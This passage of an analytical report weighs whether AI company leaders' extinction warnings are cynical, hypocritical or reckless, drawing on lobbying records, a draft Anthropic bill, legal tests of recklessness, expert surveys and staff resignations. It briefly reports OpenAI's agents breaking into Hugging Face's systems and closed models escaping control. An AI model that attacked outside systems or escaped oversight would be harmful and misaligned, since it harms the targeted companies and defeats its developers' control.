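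The evidence for Shoker's own example is stronger. The Future of Life Institute found that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved from banning military uses of their models to seeking defence work. Few of the lawsuits and bills of 2026 concern that change. The change may have received little attention for other reasons, such as secrecy, and nobody has shown that the companies raised extinction to hide it.

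### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker, a partisan website sympathetic to him, traced the charge to a May 2025 podcast. On the podcast, Sacks accepted that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry, but he complained that Anthropic exaggerated such worries far beyond the evidence, and he thought it had an agenda.

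By August 2026 Sacks could point to a specific proposal from Amodei and Hassabis for a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers. He said "self-regulating" was a fig leaf, because the body would answer to the government and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. A start-up may run out of money during a long wait for approval that a trillion-dollar company can survive.

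Anthropic would have to wait in that queue too. Sacks warned that the proposal would slow American companies so much that China would win, and it would be strange for a company seeking profit to lobby for that. The proposal would be regulatory capture only if it hurt Anthropic's rivals more than it hurt Anthropic. The company has long answered that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. In California's SB 53, for example, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such exemptions protect start-ups, but a well-funded challenger could outgrow them just as it became a serious competitor.

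Some critics instead suspect the companies of acting as a cartel. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes the view that the companies have spent vast sums on a race none of them can win, and are calling for a slowdown because they want to spend less. An agreed slowdown would spare every company the cost of keeping up with the others. But it would not cancel contracts already signed, and Anthropic needs fast growth to pay for its own, so a slowdown could hurt it badly.

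### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that all these stories are clearly false. He writes that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander is not neutral, since in 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may destroy humanity, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees he cites.

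To support his first point, he cites a survey in which over half of AI researchers, most of them academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He also names two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio became an activist the same year. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Others gave up jobs at AI companies, and Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon risked large amounts of equity by leaving.

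Alexander slightly overstates the independence of these witnesses. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Paul Christiano, whom he also cites, worked with Amodei at OpenAI and wrote a well-known paper on AI safety with him. People who know one another can share mistakes, but they can't all be protecting Anthropic's market share, and Coxon gave up a stake in the company. Their warnings are strong evidence that the companies did not invent the danger to sell their products, but weaker evidence about why the companies talk about it, since a company can profit from repeating something true.

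The second point is the strongest, at least for Amodei. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, he took part in a discussion of how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who told OpenAI's executives how a coalition of laboratories might avert such a race. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

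Amodei's call in September 2026 for a coordinated slowdown resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, when he had no company to protect. He is unlikely to have started building an alibi as early as 2013.

The other leaders' histories are weaker evidence that their warnings are sincere. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, a year before he helped to found OpenAI. Altman predicted the end of the world in 2015, also before OpenAI, but added that people would create great companies in the meantime. He was running a firm that invested in start-ups, so he already connected the danger with a business opportunity. Neither man's early remarks explain why the warnings grew so much louder in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems that July, which would alarm a sincere person, but the leaders may instead have been motivated by the approaching share sales.

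Events since then support Alexander's third point. If the companies were trying to win over the public and the government, they did it badly. In June the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national-security grounds. Any company that announces how dangerous its products are runs that risk. Campaigners now quote the leaders' warnings against them in court. One national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and thezvi notes that the companies' chief executives have become less popular than politicians.

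But companies do adopt bad strategies, and a strategy that fails with voters may work on investors. A plot is less likely because it would be foolish, but that is the weakest of Alexander's three reasons for thinking there was none.

### Sincere warnings can still be biased

All of Alexander's evidence is about whether the leaders mean what they say, and some of their critics already accept that they do. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a polemic against Amodei and his allies, concedes that most of those giving warnings are sincere but accuses them of thinking that only they can be trusted with the technology.

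Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a milder and more convincing case. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes him as saying that many of these views about safety are "very genuinely held". But OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums, and he thinks they have little to protect them from competition, so he fears that governments will let them form a "safety cartel".

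That competition comes largely from open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without paying the developer for each use. Many are Chinese. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that they were just over four months behind the best closed American models. In July OpenAI and Anthropic, normally bitter rivals, both warned American policymakers about the dangers of Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious". She thinks the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial ones.

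The warnings about open-weight models have some substance. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can alter the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then share the altered copy. Catherine Flick, an ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this makes misuse hard to prevent and that she doubts the research benefits make up for it. But the most alarming escapes of 2026 involved closed American models. A company that sincerely worried about both dangers would still be biased if it lobbied harder about the one its competitors cause.

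Alexander's history of Amodei cannot refute this charge. Amodei believed AI was dangerous before he had a financial interest in it, so the interest cannot have caused the belief. But he formed his views about which companies should build AI, and which rules they should follow, while running one of those companies. If self-interest has distorted his thinking, it is more likely to have affected these views than his belief that AI is dangerous.

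### How the companies have lobbied

The positions companies take on specific bills make it possible to check their motives. A company seeking regulatory capture would support rules that burdened newcomers more than itself. A company whose alarm was only talk would call for regulation in general but oppose any particular rule that bound it. A company that meant what it said would accept rules that burdened it, including some that didn't apply to all its rivals.

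The table shows the positions of five developers, drawn mainly from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to 3 June 2026. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules, and Sneha Revanur, one of the experts who grade the companies for it, founded Encode, which sponsored California's SB 1047. The Institute's grades are therefore open to dispute, but the companies' positions are public. "None listed" means the Institute recorded no position.

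| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk supported it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | No public stance | Trade group opposed | No public stance | No public stance |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | None listed | None listed | Trade groups opposed | Opposed through affiliated groups | No public stance |
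| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | No public stance |
| California SB 813 (introduced in 2025) | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Federal pre-emption of state AI laws | Opposed in 2025; its 2026 draft bill would override some state rules | Supported | Wanted federal leadership | Supported | No public stance |

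SB 1047 is the most informative of these bills because it was the most demanding and spared small companies. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut the models down. Critics, including LeCun, feared that the bill would concentrate power in the largest companies, yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all fought it. California's governor vetoed it in September 2024.

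SB 813 would have been a test of Baker's theory that companies issue the warnings to gain protection from lawsuits. The original bill would have let a developer certified by a private safety body use the certificate as a defence when sued over harm its model had caused. A company afraid of liability should have liked that provision. The companies have no recorded position on it, but they often leave lobbying to trade groups, so this does not settle whether they liked it.

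### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Altman's first major appeal for regulation looked like an attempt at regulatory capture. In May 2023 he suggested to the Senate that a federal agency should license the most capable models, and licences tend to favour companies that already have the staff and money to get them. But that same year OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken their AI Act, arguing that general models such as GPT-4 should be exempt from its strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before models are released would be disastrous.

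In 2025 OpenAI also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, urging him to align the state's rules with federal and global guidelines and not add more. It took no public position on SB 53, but the bill would have had little effect if Newsom had followed that advice. Up to the end of 2025, the charge of hypocrisy fits OpenAI better than the charge of regulatory capture, because it asked for regulation in principle but resisted most of the rules legislators wrote.

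OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has paid for some of that resistance. He co-founded Leading the Future, a political action committee, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and he and the firm are among its main funders. The committee has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight what it calls "burdensome regulation", including safety tests before release and liability for harm. By May 2026 it had spent almost $16 million through two subsidiaries on candidates from both parties who favour a single national framework. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, says that the company does not directly fund any such committee. That distinction is fair, but Brockman's position makes his funding hard to treat as purely private.

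OpenAI also put legal pressure on its critics. During its court fight with Musk in 2025, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported. A sheriff's deputy served one subpoena at the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees about the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said OpenAI wanted a list of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists.

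Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was. Asking about funding was reasonable in a lawsuit against Musk, but it hardly explains a demand for messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

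OpenAI's position changed in 2026. It endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and on 9 September, after the cyberattack by its agents, it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Later that month Altman and Amodei both wanted independent tests of the most powerful models before release, according to ABC News. Such rules would bind OpenAI, though a national law could also give the company the relief from state laws that it had wanted for years. Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future, which had been raising money to oppose testing before release. He then co-wrote the November essay that proposed limits on superintelligence, and the group's campaigns oppose part of the policy he endorsed there.

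Google's record also looks more like hypocrisy than capture, although the evidence is thinner because its trade groups did most of the lobbying. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which Google belongs to, opposed Illinois's bill in May 2026. Two months later, Hassabis published a plan for independent testing led by the United States. Google may have disagreed with the association about the bill, but it could have stated that disagreement.

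Meta also opposed most of these bills, and in 2025 it set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to AI. But Zuckerberg has rarely claimed to want such rules, so the charge of hypocrisy doesn't fit him. Meta has behaved like an ordinary company that dislikes regulation. Because it has spent money resisting these rules, there is little reason to suspect it of spreading fear to get them passed.

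Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to explain as regulatory capture or hypocrisy. The bill would have bound xAI as well as its competitors, and he had been calling for oversight of AI since 2014. A cynic could reply that the bill would have hurt OpenAI, which was ahead in 2024, more than xAI. xAI has taken no public position on any of the later bills, which required no sacrifice from the company.

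### Anthropic and its draft bill

Until October 2026, Anthropic's lobbying record mostly supported Amodei's account of himself. The company objected to SB 1047 and helped shape the final version, which the legislature weakened on industry advice. Amodei concluded only after these changes that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed the main bills in California and Illinois. It took no official position on New York's, though its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill might be hard on smaller companies, a concern that someone trying to shut those companies out would be unlikely to raise.

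In June 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the plan "far too blunt an instrument", as Quartz reported in *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. His opposition may still have been self-interested, because large companies can handle a patchwork of state laws more easily than small ones can. However, OpenAI and Meta were as large and supported the ban.

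Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI guardrails and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. The gift is a weak costly signal because it was tiny compared with Anthropic's cash reserves. Anthropic's newly rich employees may donate too. In *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI safety, Leicht warned that spending too narrowly and visibly could provoke a backlash, and noted that heavy spending by the industry had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

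Then Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one.

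Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would impose new federal duties and, in return, override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June Anthropic had written that, without a strong federal law, states should keep "full authority to legislate". The draft would contradict that position if it does not count as a strong federal law.

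Many safety advocates thought it did not. The obvious comparison is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. As The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* noted, that bill would let the government halt dangerous models. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found Anthropic's draft weaker on enforcement and harsher on state laws, and concluded that its policy team had put the company's business interests ahead of safety. This judgment is more damaging than Sacks's because thezvi shares Anthropic's stated fears.

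Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, viewed the draft more favourably, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other laboratories had offered. But he said it provided weaker powers than the FRONTIER Act to write detailed rules and order an emergency shutdown. He also saw a defensible reason to limit both powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to worry about such abuse, because the Pentagon had banned it in February and it had lost the use of its own best models in June. But the same limits would also restrain an honest regulator, which makes the two motives hard to separate.

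Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put proposals Anthropic had already published into legal language and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He also said some members of Congress would reject any bill that did not constrain regulation somewhere. He promised clearer protection for states' powers over evaluators and over a developer's ability to shut down its models. The draft would not change the ordinary state law that lets injured people sue, which counts against Baker's suspicion that the companies want immunity.

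Sacks called the draft regulatory capture, but it looks more like Anthropic limiting what the government can do to it than locking out its rivals. The duties fall on frontier developers, not on start-ups in general, and most of what the draft would override is regulation of Anthropic itself. A version of the charge is still worth taking seriously, because incumbents benefit most from a rule that is expensive to comply with and rarely stops anyone who complies. Regular evaluations and reports would be a minor expense for Anthropic and a larger one for a new competitor approaching the frontier, and the high threshold for blocking a model would protect companies already selling one.

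Amodei later replied to the critics. In *AI #191*, thezvi thought his answer was better than Cimino's but still found the situation troubling. On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for the government to have the power to block training as well as release. Sacks asked whether he was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for". Anthropic can answer by putting the powers Amodei asked for into the next bill it takes to Congress.

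## Recklessness: knowingly taking an unjustified risk

A chief executive who believes his own warnings isn't being cynical, but he is easier to accuse of recklessness because he can't say he never saw the danger. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the New York City Council that the companies were "being extremely reckless", as Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. In everyday speech, "reckless" means little more than "far too careless". Lawyers define it more narrowly, and their definition shows what the accusers would have to prove.

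### Intention, recklessness and negligence

The most influential American definitions come from section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws. Under the Code, a person acts purposely if he aims to cause a harm, and knowingly if he is practically certain he will cause it. People ordinarily call both intention. He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and if doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He acts negligently if he should have noticed such a risk but didn't, and the lapse was just as gross.

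Suppose the brakes on a haulier's lorry fail and the lorry kills a pedestrian. The haulier was reckless if his mechanic had warned him about the brakes and he sent the lorry out anyway to meet a deadline. He was negligent if he had never had the brakes checked. But if he knew about the brakes and took the lorry out because it was the only way to get a dying man to hospital, he may not have been reckless, since his purpose might justify the risk.

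Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, sets a lower bar for negligence. Any failure to take reasonable care is enough, even if it is not gross. The American Law Institute's current summary of tort law sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must have known of the risk, or known facts that would make it obvious to anyone in their position. The precaution they skipped must also have been so slight a burden, compared with the danger, that skipping it showed indifference to the risk.

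The law mostly punishes recklessness only after somebody gets hurt. The Code makes reckless endangerment a minor crime even if no harm follows, but a prosecutor would still have to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt. Moral judgment doesn't require harm, since a man who fires a rifle into a crowd has done something terrible even if he hits nobody. This difference matters for AI because no court would exist after human extinction. When the accusers call the leaders reckless about humanity's survival, they are therefore making a moral charge, though they take its two main elements, awareness and lack of justification, from the law.

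### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with a cargo of flour. The man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. Three years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame, and he put the question as algebra. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. The owner owes the precaution if

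B < P × L

Suppose a company wants to test how well its new model can break into computers. There is a 2% chance that the model will escape from the test and do $1 billion of damage, so P × L is $20 million. A properly isolated test system would cost $5 million. Since $5 million is less than $20 million, the company is negligent if it runs the test without that system.

That calculation assumes that the isolated system removes the whole risk. If it only halved the risk, it would still save $10 million on average and be worth buying. If it brought the risk down from 2% to 1.8%, it would save only $2 million, and the company could reasonably do without it. The decision depends on how much of the risk a precaution removes, which is often the hardest thing to know about a new technology.

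Recklessness also requires that the managers knew about the danger, say because an engineer had sent them a memo about it, and that the precaution was cheap relative to the loss it would have prevented. If a company refused to spend $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, a jury might think it had only made a bad decision. But if managers who had read the memo turned down a $50,000 change to the network that would have prevented the same loss, they would look indifferent to what happened to other people.

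A company can't escape liability by showing that its whole industry is equally careless. Hand settled this in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although most of the trade did without them. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. It argues that Anthropic gets praise for restraint only because observers judge it against other AI companies.

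### Why the formula breaks down for extinction

The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, 8 billion lives come to about $100 quadrillion, or nearly a thousand years of the world's economic output. A 10% chance of such a loss would justify spending $10 quadrillion, which is more money than anyone has. A one-in-a-million chance would justify spending $100 billion, and it is easy to think of catastrophes with that probability. When L is this large, nearly every precaution passes the test, so the test can't separate sensible precautions from foolish ones.

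Multiplying the price regulators put on one life by 8 billion isn't a reliable way to value the loss of everyone. Regulators base that price on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and nobody has a comparable figure for the certain death of everyone. Some philosophers think extinction would be far worse than 8 billion deaths because it would also prevent every future generation. Others think people who never exist don't lose anything.

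Estimates of P also vary widely. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put it at 60% to 80%. Others called the evidence for such a catastrophe very weak, and some said that too little was known for anyone to estimate the probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI's dangers, lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, at least 6,000 times lower than the Chalmers professors'.

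The formula works much better for smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record in forecasting contests, put it at 70%. A precaution that made a $100 billion disaster one percentage point less likely would be worth up to $1 billion. A leader who dismisses extinction as science fiction could still be reckless about a disaster of that size, and the accusers could show this without settling any philosophical questions.

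### The argument in four premises

Most accusers have the larger catastrophe in mind, and their case doesn't need a price for it. It goes like this:

1. The leaders believe that AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe.
2. They go on building more powerful AI anyway.
3. No benefit justifies a risk that large.
4. The people at risk have not consented to it.
5. Therefore the leaders are reckless.

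Apart from the premise about consent, this argument follows the Code's definition fairly closely. The accusers add that premise because a danger that someone may accept for himself can be intolerable when another person imposes it on him.

### What the leaders believe

Two of the four best-known leaders have given numbers.

| Leader | Date | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | October 2023 | A 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
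| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | March 2024 | A chance of about 10–20% that AI ends humanity |
| Elon Musk | February 2025 | A 20% chance of annihilation |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | January 2023 | No number; the bad case is "lights out for all of us" |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | July 2025 | No number, because one would suggest false precision; the risk is above zero and probably not negligible |

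These figures don't all measure the same thing. Musk was talking about the end of humanity, whereas Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a disaster that most people survive. Each man was also answering an interviewer's question off the cuff. But a risk can be substantial without a precise number, and in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

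The leaders may say bleaker things in private than in public. In resignation posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Marks was speaking for himself, and neither man named an executive, but their accounts fit what the leaders have said openly. The accusers can safely claim that Amodei and Musk believe the risk is substantial, and probably that Altman and Hassabis do too.

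### Is the belief reasonable?

LeCun thinks the danger these men fear isn't real. He has argued for years that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that current language models lack the understanding and planning ability a takeover would need, and that engineers will make advanced AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

If LeCun is right, the leaders are taking no substantial risk of extinction, and the legal charge fails however worried they are. They would still be morally at fault. A man who points a pistol at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing one of its ten chambers is loaded, is still to blame even if the gun turns out to be empty. LeCun's argument is a defence of the technology, and it would be odd for Amodei to adopt it, since he would first have to give up his own estimate of the risk.

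The best evidence on whether other experts share the leaders' fears is the survey that Alexander cited. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, collected the responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

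AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because some respondents gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the same question in the 2023 edition had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across this and two other versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

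People often quote these results carelessly. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher described the median view as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered people surviving but permanently losing control of their future, so the figure for death alone could be lower. The answers are guesses about something that has never happened, and AI Impacts itself warns that experts may be poor at making them.

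Nine in ten of the researchers invited did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics underrate its method, partly because she described an earlier edition too briefly. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. That gap makes the survey a fairly independent check on what those companies' leaders believe. The news site Cybernews got much the same result from a smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported.

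In a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. They can still take the risk seriously without ranking it first. Amodei's 25% is higher than most researchers' estimates, but not eccentric. The survey also makes it hard for any leader to claim ignorance. The head of a leading AI company who had never considered a danger that half the field takes seriously would be negligent rather than reckless, which is a weak defence.

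### What they go on doing

None of the companies has permanently stopped building more powerful models, though they have paused some of their work. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. The training began less than seven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

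The argument is weaker here than it looks, because the leaders' risk estimates may not describe the risk their own companies are taking. Amodei's 25% referred to how the arrival of advanced AI might turn out across every company and country, not to the chance that Anthropic's next model would cause a disaster. A leader could think the overall danger is very high but the danger from his next model is tiny, and plan to stop before his models become that dangerous. Whether his company adds to the overall danger at all depends on whether competitors would build the same thing anyway.

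That defence depends on knowing when to stop, and Evan Hubinger's account makes it hard to believe that a company would. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote in September that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Coxon told the council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. If they are right, a company that advances in small steps may not recognise the step that goes too far.

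### Could the benefits justify the risk?

The usual defence of speed is that AI could save lives, so delay would lead to deaths. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the extreme version in 2023, writing that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". Amodei made a gentler case in 2024, when he wrote that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If he is even partly right, some people would die because of a year's delay.

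About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is an absurdly optimistic assumption, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths. But if the delay made the extinction of 8 billion people one percentage point less likely, it would save 80 million lives on average. Given Amodei's estimate of the danger, even the most optimistic view of AI's benefits can't justify rushing if a year of safety work would reduce the risk that much.

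LeCun's estimate reverses the answer. If the whole risk is below 0.01%, a delay that removed all of it would save fewer than 800,000 lives on average, so delaying would be a mistake if AI could prevent just over 1% of a year's deaths. Andreessen would presumably say that a delay wouldn't reduce the risk at all, in which case it would only do harm. The argument that delay causes deaths is therefore strong for people who think AI is safe or that extra time would be wasted, but weak for a leader who believes there is a 25% chance of disaster and says that safety research needs time to catch up.

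The researchers in the AI Impacts survey didn't agree about speed either. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Half of them saw at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes, so many probably saw that risk without wanting a slowdown. They may have thought the benefits outweighed the risk, or that slowing down wouldn't help. In the smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, but the two polls are too different to prove that opinion changed.

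Altman came close to defending this trade-off himself when he told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Politico published the remarks the day before the New York hearing. "Some bad things" need not include a catastrophe, and other useful technologies, such as the car, have also harmed people. When council members asked the companies why the public should accept this trade-off, their witnesses replied that the risk of catastrophe wasn't acceptable and did not argue that the benefits justified it.

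That answer concedes most of what the accusers need to show. Amodei once told Congress that AI models were like cars or planes, useful machines that can kill if designed badly. If Anyone Builds It calls the comparison disingenuous because he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. That may be harsh, since he was asking for safety tests at the time. But the design standard for aircraft is no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, and no regulator would let an airline carry passengers at Amodei's odds, however useful the flight.

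### Who agreed to this?

The accusers think AI company leaders resemble a surgeon who operates on a stranger who has refused the operation. That surgeon does a serious wrong even if the stranger recovers. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten, but only if the patient knows the odds and wants to go ahead.

The obvious objection is that nobody asks individuals to consent to public risks. People who live under a flight path never agreed to it, and if everyone had a veto, no one could build a power station. In a democracy, voters consent through their governments, and the American government has let the companies continue. Hundreds of millions of people also choose to use their products.

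This reply would be better if governments had decided the matter, but Congress has set no limit on how much danger a model may pose, and people in other countries, who face the same danger, can't vote in American elections. Using ChatGPT to write a letter also doesn't mean accepting a risk of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not to stop, so they haven't agreed to the present pace. Consent also has to be informed, and the companies can't say how large the risk is. The accusers therefore have good reason to say that the public hasn't consented, though a lack of consent alone wouldn't make a small and worthwhile risk reckless.

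### What departing staff have said

Only insiders can describe how much care AI company leaders take in private, and for years safety researchers have been resigning over what they saw as too little. The best-known early case was Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever. He resigned in May 2024, writing that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do.

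Leike then joined Anthropic. He had criticized one company's priorities and evidently thought another could do the work responsibly. Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was more damaging because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly". According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to be as careful.

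If Coxon is right that only Anthropic's employees fully see the danger, they are closer to recklessness and OpenAI's employees are closer to negligence. The more safety-minded company would then be more culpable, at least for its state of mind. This follows from any definition of recklessness that depends on awareness, though it may seem unfair. Anthropic would not necessarily be the more dangerous company, because its understanding of the risk could also lead it to take more precautions.

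### The New York hearing

On 5 October Coxon repeated his charges to all 51 members of the New York City Council, who were considering ten bills on AI. He came voluntarily. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified by video under subpoena.

Coxon said that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Anthropic had already reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May, which supports his claim about how much code AI writes. His claim about checking matters more for recklessness, because reading code is an old precaution that takes fairly little effort.

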